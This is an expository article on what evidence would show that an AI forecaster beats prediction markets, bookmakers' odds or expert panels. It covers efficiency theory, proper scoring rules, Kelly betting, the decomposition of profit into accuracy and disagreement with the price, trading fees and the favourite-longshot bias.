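# What evidence would show that an AI's judgment beats an efficient human aggregate

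## What an efficient aggregate is and what it means to beat one

People can often look up an estimate of how likely a future event is. A prediction market quotes a price, a bookmaker offers odds, or a research group publishes the median forecast from a panel. Each is an aggregate, a single probability formed from many people's judgments. Aggregates have done well on elections, sport and world politics, and individual experts rarely outperform them for long. Developers of AI systems, chiefly large language models that read the news and return a probability, have recently begun comparing their systems with these aggregates. Some report an edge, meaning a real, repeatable advantage in accuracy or profit. How strong this evidence is depends on which aggregate the system was compared with and what its developers counted as winning.

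### From prices and odds to probabilities

Contracts on a prediction market usually pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not, so the price in dollars can be read as a probability. On the day before the 2008 US presidential election, a contract on Barack Obama's victory cost $0.92 at the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) interprets that price as a 92% chance. A trader who thought the chance was 97% would have expected to gain five cents on each contract, and such traders push the price up by buying.

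This reading ignores interest and any premium for bearing risk. *Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows that these matter little over short periods. An investor who puts the chance at 60% and must wait ten days for the money would pay $0.599 at a discount rate of 4% a year, and $0.597 even at 20%. Over a year, the same 4% lowers the price to $0.577, unless the exchange pays interest on the stake. An AI that answered 60% would then seem to disagree with the market, even though traders also put the chance at 60%.

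Bookmakers' odds need one more step before they can be used as probabilities. Decimal odds give the total payout per unit staked, so the inverse of the odds is the implied probability. If a football match has odds of 1.80 on the home side, 3.60 on the draw and 4.80 on the visitors, the inverses are 0.556, 0.278 and 0.208, which sum to 1.042. The excess of 0.042 is the bookmaker's margin, called the overround. Dividing each inverse by 1.042 gives probabilities of 0.533, 0.267 and 0.200, which sum to 1. Margins differ between firms. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) puts the margin at 2.5% for Pinnacle and about 4.5% for the other bookmakers in its data.

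Proportional rescaling assumes that the bookmaker spreads the margin evenly. The favourite-longshot bias, in which bets on unlikely outcomes tend to lose more, gives some reason to doubt this. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) cites several published alternatives. One known method raises the inverse odds to a common power, chosen so that the results sum to 1. In the example, it yields 0.542, 0.263 and 0.195. Changing the method moves the favourite's probability by almost a percentage point, which is not small compared with the edges at issue. A comparison between an AI and "the odds" should therefore state which conversion it uses.

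### What makes a price efficient

The classic definition comes from the economist Eugene Fama, who wrote in *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970) that a market is efficient when prices "fully reflect" all available information. He conceded that this was too general to test, so he distinguished three forms of efficiency by the information that prices reflect: past prices alone (weak), all public information (semi-strong), and private information as well (strong). On his account, traders can disagree about what the news means without making the market inefficient, but it is inefficient if some of them can consistently make better evaluations of the available information than those reflected in prices. The makers of an AI forecaster claim nearly the same thing when they say that it beats the market using public text.

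In Burton Malkiel's later wording, quoted in Franzoni's (2026) lecture slides, a price is efficient with respect to some information if revealing that information to every trader would not change the price. As a thought experiment, one can imagine publishing the AI's forecast to the whole market and seeing whether the price moves.

In a sequel two decades later, also titled *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1991) called the strict version of the definition "surely false" because gathering information and trading on it always cost something. He thought Michael Jensen's version more sensible, in which prices reflect information up to the point where the profit from acting on it no longer exceeds the cost. Jensen's version best suits betting, where a price is efficient when no available information allows a profit from it after costs. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and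 Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, instead call a market efficient when its prices are accurate and do not lean towards the candidate its traders prefer. This definition concerns forecasts and does not involve profit.

Why the strict version must fail is the subject of Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Suppose that the price already contained everything research could reveal. Nobody who paid for research could earn the money back, so nobody would pay. But a price with no research behind it is easy to improve on, and somebody would start paying again. Neither state can last. In their model an asset's return has one part that a trader can observe for a fee *c* and another part that nobody can observe. Traders who do not pay try to infer the first part from the price, which random changes in supply blur. People switch between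 the two groups until both are equally well off, and at that point

Var(return | price) ÷ Var(return | research) = e^(2*ac*),

where *a* measures aversion to risk. The left side compares the uncertainty of someone who sees only the price with that of someone who has done the research. If research is free the ratio is 1 and the price tells all; the dearer the research, the more the price leaves out. Grossman and Stiglitz call the result an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

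So small edges ought to exist, roughly as large as the cost of finding them. An AI that cheaply reads what analysts read at great expense could gain such an edge, and could lose it once other traders ran similar systems. Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, argue more generally that stable patterns disappear when many investors discover them.

An efficient price can still be far from the outcome. The fair price of a $1 bet on heads is 50 cents, which differs from the payoff by 50 cents on every toss. Real markets have similarly large errors when the contest is close. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (Angelini and De Angelis, 2026) studied 1,421 basketball games on Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange. The last prices before the game matched the frequency of wins almost exactly, and a regression of results on prices had a slope of 0.985,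 where 1 would be perfect. Yet prices differed from the results by an average of 0.397. Games that the market "got wrong" are therefore not evidence of inefficiency.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Some authors sum the squares over both outcomes of a yes-or-no question, which doubles every figure. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its best value is 0, it has no lower limit, and it penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event does not occur, a forecast of 90% has a Brier score of 0.81 and a log score of −2.3, while a forecast of 99% has a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score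 of −4.6.

Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term is the randomness of the event itself, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for differing from the true chance, and it is zero only when *p* = *q*. Expected absolute error, by contrast, is not always lowest at *p* = *q*. When the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has an expected error of 0.30, so a forecaster can score better by exaggerating.

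The formula also shows how little a real edge improves the score. If a market price is 0.60 when the true chance is 0.65, the mispricing is serious, but a forecaster who knew the true chance would improve on the price's expected Brier score by only 0.0025. The other 0.2275 is due to chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The same formula accounts for the basketball figures. If prices are calibrated, a price of *p* has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*) and an expected absolute error of exactly twice that. Angelini and De Angelis report a Brier score of 0.199 and an absolute error of 0.397.

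An AI can be well calibrated without doing better than the market. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 60% chance happen 60% of the time. Goel and colleagues observe that it rains or snows in New York on about 121 days a year, so someone who forecasts a 33% chance every day is calibrated but lacks discrimination, the ability to separate likely days from unlikely ones. The score gap measures whether a forecaster beat the market. It is the difference between the forecaster's accuracy and the market's on the same questions, signed so that a positive gap means the forecaster did better. Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable because the unavoidable part of the score differs from one set to another.

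### Three claims under one phrase

"The AI beats the market" may mean that the AI is more accurate than the market, that its forecasts contain information the price doesn't, or that somebody could make money by betting on them. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the others.

Greater accuracy means a positive score gap, and it is what people usually mean by beating an aggregate. It is easier for an AI to add information to the aggregate than to be more accurate. Suppose a price typically misses the true probability by 0.05 and an AI misses it by 0.08, with unrelated errors. Although the AI is the worse forecaster, a blend with 72% of the weight on the price and 28% on the AI cuts the avoidable part of the Brier score from the price's 0.0025 to 0.0018. Researchers check for added information with an encompassing test, a regression that tests whether the AI's forecast still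 helps predict the outcome once the price is included.

Company earnings provide a real case, with human analysts in the AI's place. Gómez-Cram and colleagues studied contracts on whether firms would beat the analysts' consensus, traded on the cryptocurrency-based exchange Polymarket. They measured how well surprises relative to the analysts' and the market's expectations explained the jump in the share price on the day of the announcement. Surprise relative to the analysts explained 3.6% of the variation, and surprise relative to the market explained 4.0%. Together they explained 5.8%, with each contributing. The analysts' forecasts were less accurate than the market's but still contained information that the market price lacked.

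A forecast can be more accurate than the market price and still not make a profit, because a bettor pays the margin or the gap between buying and selling prices. Angelini and De Angelis found that during basketball games, Kalshi prices moved by only about 0.64 of a point in the first minute after each one-point change in their statistical model's win probability. The rest tended to follow over the next several minutes, so the model contained information that the price did not yet reflect. But anyone who bought at the asking price and sold at the bid would still have lost money.

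A betting strategy can also profit without better judgment than the aggregate. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) describes a strategy that took its probabilities from the average closing odds of many bookmakers and used them to choose which individual bookmakers' offers to bet on. The strategy made no forecasts of its own, and its 3.5% return in simulation came from single firms whose odds were out of line with the average.

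### Which aggregates are hardest to beat

As a rule of thumb, the hardest aggregate to beat is the closing odds of a high-volume bookmaker, the last odds before the event starts. Prices on a busy exchange come next, then thinly traded or play-money markets, and then the median forecast of an ordinary panel. The evidence for this order is uneven and barely separates the first two.

There is fairly good evidence that closing prices are more accurate than earlier ones. In Angelini and De Angelis's basketball data, the Brier score fell from 0.204 a day ahead to 0.199 at the close, an improvement of 0.0046 with a standard error of 0.0013. Bouchard's undergraduate thesis, *Information and Market Efficiency* (2019), reports average errors of 0.0211 for opening lines and 0.0163 for closing lines across 11,863 baseball games. Those errors compare the favourites' implied chances with their overall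 share of wins, so they measure calibration more than accuracy in individual games. Bouchard also found that the lines that moved furthest tended to be less accurate. *The Performance of Betting Lines for Predicting the Outcome of NFL Games* (2012) found no significant difference between opening and closing lines in American football, but the line moved by two points or more in only about a tenth of the games, so there was little difference to detect.

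An AI that forecasts just before the game, but is scored against the previous day's price, gains 0.0046 without better judgment than the market's. That is more than the 0.0025 it would gain by perfectly correcting a five-point mispricing.

The best recent comparison for exchanges is the 2024 US presidential election. Using trading data that Kalshi supplied, Crane and Strumpf computed daily Brier scores for the national race. Kalshi, Polymarket, the British exchange Betfair and the UK bookmakers all scored between 0.166 and 0.185. PredictIt, which capped each trader at $850 a contract, scored 0.219, and three well-known poll-based models scored from 0.241 to 0.252. This fits the rule of thumb, but all these daily scores depend on a single result. The markets had given Donald Trump better chances than the models did, and he won. If he had lost, the order would probably have been reversed.

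In the same study, the FiveThirtyEight model beat Kalshi's markets on 24 seats in the House of Representatives. Those markets opened six days before the vote and drew less than $250,000 in total. The model scored 0.192 against the markets' 0.241 (lower is better), and a trader who trusted the model would have made money. Markets with this little activity are common. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that even in politics, the subject with the highest median activity on Kalshi, the median market had only 127 trades. An AI tested on a broad sample of exchange questions will therefore mostly have been compared with prices that few people had tried to correct.

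A thinly traded market can look accurate when compared with a weak benchmark. The earnings contracts that Gómez-Cram and colleagues studied averaged about $23,000 in volume. On the day before the announcement, the contracts' prices favored the correct outcome 77% of the time, compared with 62% for analysts' recent forecasts. But because 74% of the firms beat the consensus, predicting "beat" every time would have come within three percentage points of the market's accuracy and exceeded the analysts' by 12.

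Goel and colleagues measured how much markets gain over crude methods in predicting the results of more than 7,000 American football games and nearly 20,000 baseball games, and the opening-weekend revenue of 97 films. Their football model used only the home side's historical win rate of 58% and each team's share of wins over its last 16 games. In predicting the final points difference, the Las Vegas betting market had a typical error of 13.3 points. The model's error was 0.4 points (3%) larger than the market's, and the average guess of entrants in an online contest was only 0.1 points worse than the market. A forecast that ignored the teams had a typical error of 14.5 points. In baseball, the market and an equivalent model performed equally well to two decimal places. For film revenue, a play-money exchange was 6% better than a model built on screen counts and web searches.

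Goel and colleagues concluded that markets offer modest benefits for most practical decisions, but their results also show how hard a market can be to beat. Simple methods came close to the football market's accuracy, but none beat it. When the researchers added corrections for individual teams to the betting line, the error stayed at 13.3, and most of that remaining error was luck. Matching Las Vegas improves the Brier score by only about 0.03 over ignoring which teams are playing. If an AI appeared to improve on such a market by a further 0.02, an error in the test would be a likelier explanation than insight.

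Panels of forecasters are harder to place, because so much depends on who sits on them. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, compared play-money markets with forecasting polls, in which people state probabilities and an algorithm pools them. They used 136 questions from a geopolitical tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Each format had a large ordinary crowd of over 400 people and a small elite one of 120 to 140, drawn from the top 2% of earlier seasons (the "superforecasters"). Halved to the usual 0–1 scale, the Brier scores were:

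| | Ordinary crowd | Elite crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Play-money market | 0.108 | 0.087 |
| Forecasting poll | 0.102 | 0.078 |

The difference in accuracy between markets and polls was within the range of chance (p = 0.13). Elite forecasters were about 21% more accurate than the other crowd, a difference outside that range. The researchers did not randomly assign elite forecasters to markets or polls, which weakens the comparison of the two formats within that group.

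How forecasts were combined mattered, but less than who made them. The full algorithm favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and then pushed the result away from 50%; with the setting for ordinary teams, a pooled 70% became 78%. A plain average of the elite forecasters still beat the full algorithm applied to the ordinary crowd by 15%. A panel's median may therefore be the easiest aggregate to beat or one of the harder ones, depending on who is on the panel. The tournament had no real-money market, so its results don't show how an elite panel would have done against liquid prices on the same questions.

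## Why accuracy and betting profit can come apart

For one particular way of betting and one particular measure of accuracy, a forecaster who is more accurate than a market will make money from it, and one who is less accurate will lose money. With other stakes, a more accurate forecaster can lose money and a less accurate one can make money, even when trading is free. Trading costs further weaken the link between accuracy and profit.

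### Kelly's growth rule

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how a gambler with private information should bet if the aim is to make the bankroll grow as fast as possible in the long run. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, a simulated season of football betting for AI agents, give his result in modern form. The bettor splits the whole bankroll across the possible outcomes in proportion to the probability she gives each. If the market prices an outcome at *q*, a dollar on it returns 1/*q* dollars when it happens. A bettor who gave that outcome a probability of *p* therefore sees her bankroll multiplied by *p*/*q*. With *p\** for the true probabilities, the expected logarithm of this multiple is

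growth = Σ *p\** ln(*p*/*q*) = D(*p\**‖*q*) − D(*p\**‖*p*).

Here D(*p\**‖*q*) = Σ *p\** ln(*p\**/*q*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities *q* are from the true probabilities *p\** and is zero only when they match. The bankroll grows when the forecaster's probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's, and shrinks when they are further away. Growth also equals the expected difference between the forecaster's log score and the market's, so accuracy and profit coincide when accuracy is measured by log score.

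For a yes-or-no contract, Kelly's rule is to stake a fraction (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) of the bankroll, where *p* is the forecaster's probability and *q* is the price, and keep the rest in cash. If the price is 0.60 and the true chance is 0.65, a forecaster who says 0.65 stakes 12.5%, and her bankroll grows by about 0.5% a bet, or 70% over a hundred bets. A forecaster who says 0.70 is also right that the contract is underpriced, but he stakes 25%, and his bankroll does not grow.

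The result assumes that the odds contain no margin, that the bet does not move the price, and that the bettor reinvests everything over a long series of similar bets. It also assumes that she sizes every bet as if her forecast were correct, which is why overconfidence does so much damage under Kelly's rule. A bettor who stakes less than the rule prescribes can profit with a forecast that would ruin someone who followed the rule strictly.

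### Profit as accuracy plus disagreement

Expected profit in dollars behaves differently from compound growth. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, split it into parts, one of which is the score gap. The derivation is shortest for the Brier score and a yes-or-no contract. Let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster buys 2(*p* − *q*) contracts, so that she bets more the further she is from the price; a negative number means betting on "no". Each contract costs *q* and pays *y*, which makes her profit 2(*p* − *q*)(*y* − *q*). The score gap is the market's squared error minus hers:

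(*q* − *y*)² − (*p* − *y*)² = (*p* − *q*)(2*y* − *p* − *q*).

Subtract this from the profit and everything involving *y* cancels. What remains is (*p* − *q*)², so

profit = score gap + (*p* − *q*)².

The equation holds whether or not the event happens, so it also holds for the average over any set of bets. Its last term is never negative and depends only on how far the forecast was from the price, so it is just as large when the forecaster moved away from the truth as when she moved towards it.

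Gu and colleagues prove the same for every proper score and any number of outcomes. Each proper score has a convex function *G* behind it and takes the form

*S*(*p*, *y*) = *G*(*p*) + ∇*G*(*p*)·(*e* − *p*),

where *e* is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. The matching bet is ∇*G*(*p*) − ∇*G*(*q*) contracts. For the log score, for instance, that means ln *p* − ln *q* contracts on each outcome. In place of the squared difference comes the Bregman divergence,

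*G*(*q*) − *G*(*p*) − ∇*G*(*p*)·(*q* − *p*),

which is the height of *G* at the market price above the tangent drawn at the forecast. When one adds this to the score gap, *G*(*p*) and *G*(*q*) drop out and leave [∇*G*(*p*) − ∇*G*(*q*)]·(*e* − *q*). That is the number of contracts times payoff minus price, in other words the profit.

So far the forecaster has bought everything at the quoted price. In practice a large order uses up the cheapest offers and pays more for the rest. Gu and colleagues call the extra cost the liquidity loss, and with it the full equation is

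expected profit = score gap + divergence from the price − liquidity loss.

Gu and colleagues' simplest example has a price of 0.50, a true chance of 0.60 and a forecast of 0.90. The forecast is much less accurate than the price, with an expected Brier score of 0.33 against the market's 0.25, a score gap of −0.08. Adding the divergence, 0.4² = 0.16, gives an expected profit of +0.08. (Gu and colleagues use the doubled version of the Brier score, so all three of their figures are twice as large.) The forecaster can expect a profit because the contract cost 50 cents and was worth 60, so she only had to see that it was underpriced, even though she greatly overestimated its value.

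Under Kelly's rule, she would stake 80% of her bankroll and lose about a quarter of it in a typical round. Its expected value would still rise by 16%, because a few very lucky runs pull up the average. At half the Kelly stake she would roughly break even, and at a quarter of it she would happen to bet exactly what someone who knew the true probability would bet.

The liquidity loss can cancel the benefit of disagreeing. Suppose the forecaster's purchase pushes the price up steadily from 0.50 to her forecast of 0.90. She then pays an average of 0.70 per contract for her 0.8 contracts and expects to lose 0.08, which equals the score gap. On some exchanges, an automated market maker sells the contracts, using a formula that raises the price with each purchase. Gu and colleagues show that on all such exchanges, a forecaster who trades until the price equals her forecast has an expected profit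 equal to her accuracy advantage. Kalshi and Polymarket instead match buyers with sellers through an order book, where a small order may hardly move the price.

### How the more accurate forecaster can lose

On a single yes-or-no contract without costs, a forecast closer to the truth than the price is always on the correct side of it, and any bet on that side has a positive expected profit. With three outcomes this is no longer so. In another example from Gu and colleagues, the forecaster follows Kelly's rule with one dollar:

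| Outcome | Forecast | Price | True chance | Contracts bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.4 |

Both the forecaster and the market are far off, but the forecaster is slightly closer in squared distance (0.92 against 0.98), so its expected Brier score is better. Yet the contracts it buys return an average of only 72 cents per dollar spent. The same probabilities would have earned an expected profit if the forecaster had bet in proportion to the differences between forecast and price.

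This is consistent with Kelly. The forecaster gave the most likely outcome 4%, while the market gave it 10%, and this worsens the forecaster's log score so much that the market's is better. A forecaster can therefore be more accurate than the market on one proper score and less accurate on another, and betting profit depends on the score that matches the stakes.

Betting only where the disagreement is largest can lose money too. Gu and colleagues describe a forecaster who gives an outcome a 61% chance when the market prices it at 10% and its true chance is 5%. This is her largest disagreement with the market, and a bet on it loses half its stake on average. Her Brier score is still better than the market's because she rightly gave a lower probability than the market to another outcome, which was priced at 89% but had a true chance of 10%.

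Equal stakes, which many evaluations use, have a similar weakness even with ordinary yes-or-no contracts. Suppose a forecaster considers ten contracts that all trade at 0.50. On nine, the true chance is 0.48 and she says 0.52; on the tenth, the true chance is 0.62 and she says 0.62. Her average Brier score is better than the market's because her one large correction outweighs her nine small errors. But if she buys one of each contract, she expects to lose two cents on each of the nine and gain twelve cents on the tenth, a net loss of six cents. If her stakes were proportional to her disagreement with the market price, she would expect a profit. Gu and colleagues prove that stakes of this kind are essentially the only ones that give every forecaster with a better score than the market a positive expected profit.

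### Making money with a worse model

A bettor can profit without forecasting better than the bookmaker, because the bookmaker must quote a price on every match, while the bettor chooses which prices to accept. Hubáček and Šír build a theory on this in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*. Suppose the true chance of a win is 0.5, the bookmaker's estimate is 0.3 and the bettor's is 0.7. The two estimates are equally wrong, but a bet at the bookmaker's odds makes an average profit of 67%. If the bettor's model set the odds instead, someone using the bookmaker's model could profit just as much. Wunderlich (2022), in *Sports forecasting*, calls this the profitability paradox.

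A bettor therefore gains from making different mistakes from the market's. A model that copies the price exactly can never find a bet, so Hubáček and Šír suggest training a model both to be accurate and to disagree with the bookmaker. They illustrate the bettor's advantage with an extreme case in which truth, price and forecast are three unrelated random numbers. The bettor then takes the correct side two times out of three.

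That case is less encouraging than it looks, because prices drawn at random are so inaccurate that anyone could profit by betting against the extreme ones. The theory also assumes that prices scatter evenly around the true chance. This makes high prices too high on average and low prices too low, so a bettor could profit without knowing anything about the teams. In a calibrated market, which has no such bias, a forecast earns nothing on average unless it contains information the price lacks, however much the two differ.

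Hubáček and Šír tested the idea on 9,093 professional basketball games from 2006 to 2014. Their neural network used players' match statistics, trained only on earlier seasons, and received a bonus during training for differing from the bookmaker's probability. They compared equal stakes with stakes that balance expected profit against its variability. These are the results for the version that did not have the odds among its inputs:

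| Weight on disagreement | Winners picked | Profit, equal stakes | Profit, balanced stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.6% | −5.1% | +0.4% |
| 0.4 | 67.2% | −1.7% | +1.7% |
| 0.8 | 64.9% | −0.4% | +1.1% |
| 1.0 | 61.3% | −2.6% | −1.9% |

The bookmakers' favourites won 69% of the games, and the model made its 1.7% profit while picking winners less often than that. Up to a point, making the model disagree more with the bookmakers improved its returns, even at the expense of accuracy. The evidence that the profit is real is weaker. Bets of equal size, the case for which the theory was worked out, lost money at every setting. The standard error of 0.14 points on the best result comes from ten training runs of the network, all tested on the same games, so it leaves out the luck in the games themselves. The share of winners picked is also a crude measure of how good a probability forecast is.

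Wunderlich and Memmert (2020), in *Are betting returns a useful measure of accuracy in (sports) forecasting?*, simulated betting so that the true probabilities were known. They varied the size of the bettor's and the bookmaker's errors and how similar those errors were. According to Wunderlich's account, bettors exactly as accurate as the bookmaker nearly always made money, but made less as their errors became more like the bookmaker's. Returns rose when both sides forecast less accurately, because larger pricing errors leave more to exploit. With everything else fixed, a more accurate bettor still earned more.

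Wunderlich and Memmert also placed random bets on real matches to see how much luck alone could earn. In women's tennis, random strategies returned 10% over 100 bets, or 15% over 50, often enough that such returns would not be significant at the usual 5% level. They conclude that betting returns adequately measure profitability but are not a valid measure of accuracy. Both of their objections apply to an AI system with a few dozen winning trades.

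### What a trade costs

Except for the basketball test, which used real odds, these examples leave out costs. With a bookmaker, the main cost is the overround, the margin built into the odds. In the football match described earlier, odds of 1.80 on the home side imply a probability of 0.533 once the margin is removed, but a bet needs a true probability of 0.556 to break even. A forecaster who correctly says 0.55 has improved on the market but would still lose, on average, 1% of each stake. The odds Grady and colleagues used had a larger overround, about 5.3%.

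Exchanges have a spread instead of an overround. The lowest price at which anyone will sell (the ask) is above the highest price at which anyone will buy (the bid). Researchers usually take the midpoint as the market's probability, but bettors can't count on trading at that price. Gu and colleagues extend their betting rule to exchanges by buying "yes" if the forecast is above the ask, buying "no" if it is below the bid, and otherwise not betting.

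Fees also reduce betting profit. In a 2022 filing with its US regulator, Kalshi listed a general trading fee of 0.07 × *C* × *P* × (1 − *P*), rounded up to the next cent, for *C* contracts at a price of *P* dollars, and no settlement fee. River Markets' *Kalshi fees*, a trading company's guide from 2026, lists the same 7% rate, with a maximum of 1.75 cents a contract at a price of 50 cents. Some markets have their own fees, according to Kalshi's *Fees* page. The fee per contract is smallest at prices near 0 and 1, but as a share of the money staked it is 0.07 × (1 − *P*), or 6.3% on a 10-cent contract and 0.7% on a 90-cent one.

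Suppose an AI gives an event a 58% chance and is exactly right. The bid is 53 cents and the ask is 57, so the midpoint is 55. The fee at 57 cents is 0.07 × 0.57 × 0.43, or 1.7 cents.

| | Cents per contract |
|---|---|
| True value minus midpoint | +3.0 |
| Midpoint to ask | −2.0 |
| Fee | −1.7 |
| Expected profit | −0.7 |

The trade loses money even though no forecast could be better than this one. For an order of a single contract, rounding raises the fee to two cents and the loss to one cent. Buying "yes" is profitable only if the true chance is above 0.587, and buying "no" only if it is below 0.513. Within that seven-point band, a forecaster can know the exact probability and beat the midpoint's Brier score but still have no profitable trade.

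The result depends on where the trade takes place. Polymarket US's *Trading Fee Schedule* set the fee at 0.10% of the purchase price in April 2026. With the same bid and ask, the AI's trade would have gained about 0.9 cents there. A patient trader could also do better on Kalshi by offering to buy at 55 cents and waiting. According to River Markets, these resting orders carry either no fee or a quarter of the normal one. The quarter fee would leave a gain of about 2.6 cents. But the order fills only if someone sells at that price, and people are most eager to sell when they have just seen bad news.

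Price impact limits how much a good forecast can earn. Say the true chance is 0.60 and the order book offers 200 contracts at 57 cents, 300 at 59 and 500 at 61. Before fees, buying the first 200 earns an expected $6 and the next 300 another $3, while the last 500 would lose an expected $5. A trader with this correct forecast can therefore expect to make at most $9. An evaluation that assumes unlimited trading at 57 cents would report an expected profit of $30 on the same thousand contracts.

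Money in a contract is also tied up until the event resolves, unless the trader sells early. At the 4% rate used earlier, a year's wait costs 2.3 cents on a 57-cent contract, which is more than Kalshi's fee, so a small edge on a distant event can earn less than a savings account. A trader who sells early pays the spread and usually a second fee. Gu and colleagues point out that this trader needs to be right about the next price rather than about the event. Profits from selling early are therefore more direct evidence of skill at predicting prices than of skill at predicting events.

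Finally, limits on stakes can restrict profit. Under PredictIt's old cap of $850 per contract, a bettor could buy about 1,490 shares at 57 cents each, and a three-cent edge on them would be worth about $45 before fees. Bookmakers can also cut the stakes they accept from customers who win. Even a good bet can therefore earn too little to pay for the research behind it, or for the computing time an AI spends on the question.

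### What profit and accuracy prove about each other

Betting on a forecast that adds no information to a calibrated price makes no profit on average, so profit over enough bets to rule out luck is good evidence that the prices were wrong in some way the strategy picked up. The strategy may have used better information, but it may equally have followed a known bias or found one bookmaker who was slow to change the odds. Profit is therefore poor evidence that the forecaster's probabilities were closer to the truth than the market's. In the recorded forecasts that Gu and colleagues examined, some AI models scored worse than the market but had positive simulated returns.

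Better accuracy guarantees an expected profit only when the stakes match the score and the costs are smaller than the sum of the score gap and the divergence. An AI that improves on the midpoint by a point or two on most questions may be a useful forecaster but have no profitable trades to make.

For the same reason, a losing trading record does not refute a claim of better judgment. The stakes may have been wrong, or the trading costs too high. The profit equation holds for outcomes that have already happened, so one can check by recomputing the profit on every forecast, including those that led to no trade, at the midpoint price, without fees and with stakes of 2(*p* − *q*). That profit equals the score gap plus a term that cannot be negative. If the result is still a loss, trading costs did not cause it, and the forecaster's Brier score on those questions was worse than the market's.

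## Known pricing biases and how to tell them from insight

Betting prices have some regular biases, which researchers have measured since the 1940s. A forecaster who knows these biases can improve on a market's probabilities without knowing anything about the event. A test of an AI's judgment has to separate such corrections from insight into the event.

### The favourite-longshot bias

American racetracks use pari-mutuel betting. All the money goes into one pool, the track takes a share, and the holders of winning tickets divide the rest. A horse's odds therefore depend only on its share of the money, and they are accurate if that share equals its chance of winning. Griffith (1949), in *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors*, checked this on 1,386 races. He grouped horses by their odds, multiplied the number of winners in each group by the payout per dollar, and corrected for the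 track's 13% take. If the odds were accurate, the result would equal the number of horses in the group. It was too high for favourites and too low for outsiders. Bettors were about right on horses with a 16% chance, but put too little money on likelier winners and too much on the rest. In races from August 1934, during the Depression, they were about right on horses with an 18% chance.

Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, had records of every horse that started in a US race from 1992 to 2001, about 6.4 million starts. (Odds of 4/1 pay a profit of $4 on a $1 stake.)

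| Bet | Average return |
|---|---|
| The favourite in every race | −5.5% |
| Horses at 4/1 to 9/1 | about −18% |
| Horses picked at random | −23% |
| Horses at 100/1 or longer | about −61% |

The figure for favourites depends on the definition of a favourite. *Parallax and Tax* (2019), for example, puts the loss on even-money horses at 15%. The pattern is much the same in Australia and Britain, and in studies going back to Griffith's, but Snowberg and Wolfers cite work on thousands of races in Hong Kong and Japan that found no such bias.

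In an influential 1988 article, Richard Thaler and William Ziemba suggested that bets on extreme favourites made money. Snowberg and Wolfers found no such profit in any of their data sets. A racetrack bettor who knew about the bias could lose much less than other bettors but still could not make a profit.

### Why longshots cost too much

Bettors may like risk and accept worse returns for the chance of a big win. Or they may be neutral about risk but overestimate small chances. Ordinary bets on the winner can't show which theory is right, because either can reproduce the returns exactly. If *p* is a horse's true chance of winning and *O* is its odds, the risk theory fits if some utility function *U* makes *p* × *U*(*O*) the same for every horse. The misperception theory fits if some perceived chance π(*p*) makes π(*p*) × (*O* + 1) the same for every horse.

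Snowberg and Wolfers tested the theories against each other using exactas, bets that name the first two horses in order. Single bets on a horse at 4/1 or a horse at 9/1 both lose about 18%. If bettors misjudge chances one horse at a time, an exacta on the pair should lose about the same in either order, but if they like risk, the order with the 9/1 horse first should lose more because its odds are longer. Across 197,551 exactas, the misperception model came closer to the actual price 58% of the time, with an average error of 28% against 34% for the risk model. For trifectas, which name the first three horses, it was closer 71% of the time, but its average error was 57%, so it is still a rough account.

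Bettors need not misjudge anything on average for the bias to appear. Whelan (2026), in *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*, prefers an explanation that Mukhtar Ali proposed in 1977. Suppose that a favourite has a 70% chance, and that bettors disagree about this but are right on average. At fair odds, half of them would think the favourite good value and half would prefer the outsider. Equal money on both sides would produce equal odds, which are not the fair ones. The odds must therefore settle somewhere in between, where the favourite is too cheap. If beliefs spread evenly up to σ on either side of the true chance *p*, and the track takes nothing, a $1 bet returns on average

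(1 + 2σ) × *p* ÷ (*p* + σ).

With σ = 0.1, a bet with a 10% chance returns 60 cents and a bet with a 90% chance returns $1.08.

Other explanations attribute the bias to whoever runs the betting. The economist Hyun Song Shin argued in the early 1990s that bookmakers cut the longest odds most to protect themselves against insiders, because an insider who knows that a 50/1 horse will win costs them far more than one who knows that the favourite will. This may partly explain the bias in Britain, but the bias is just as plain in American pari-mutuel pools, where no bookmaker sets the odds. *Parallax and Tax* considers whether tracks mislead bettors by publishing predictions that overstate the outsiders' chances.

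Several of these causes probably operate at once. They depend on how a market works and who bets in it, so a correction that suits one market may be wrong for another.

### Bookmakers who shade their lines

American football bettors usually bet against a point spread. If the spread is three points, bets on the favourite pay only if it wins by more than three. Bettors risk $110 to win $100, so they must win 52.4% of their bets to break even. The popular view was that bookmakers set spreads to split the money evenly and profit from the commission.

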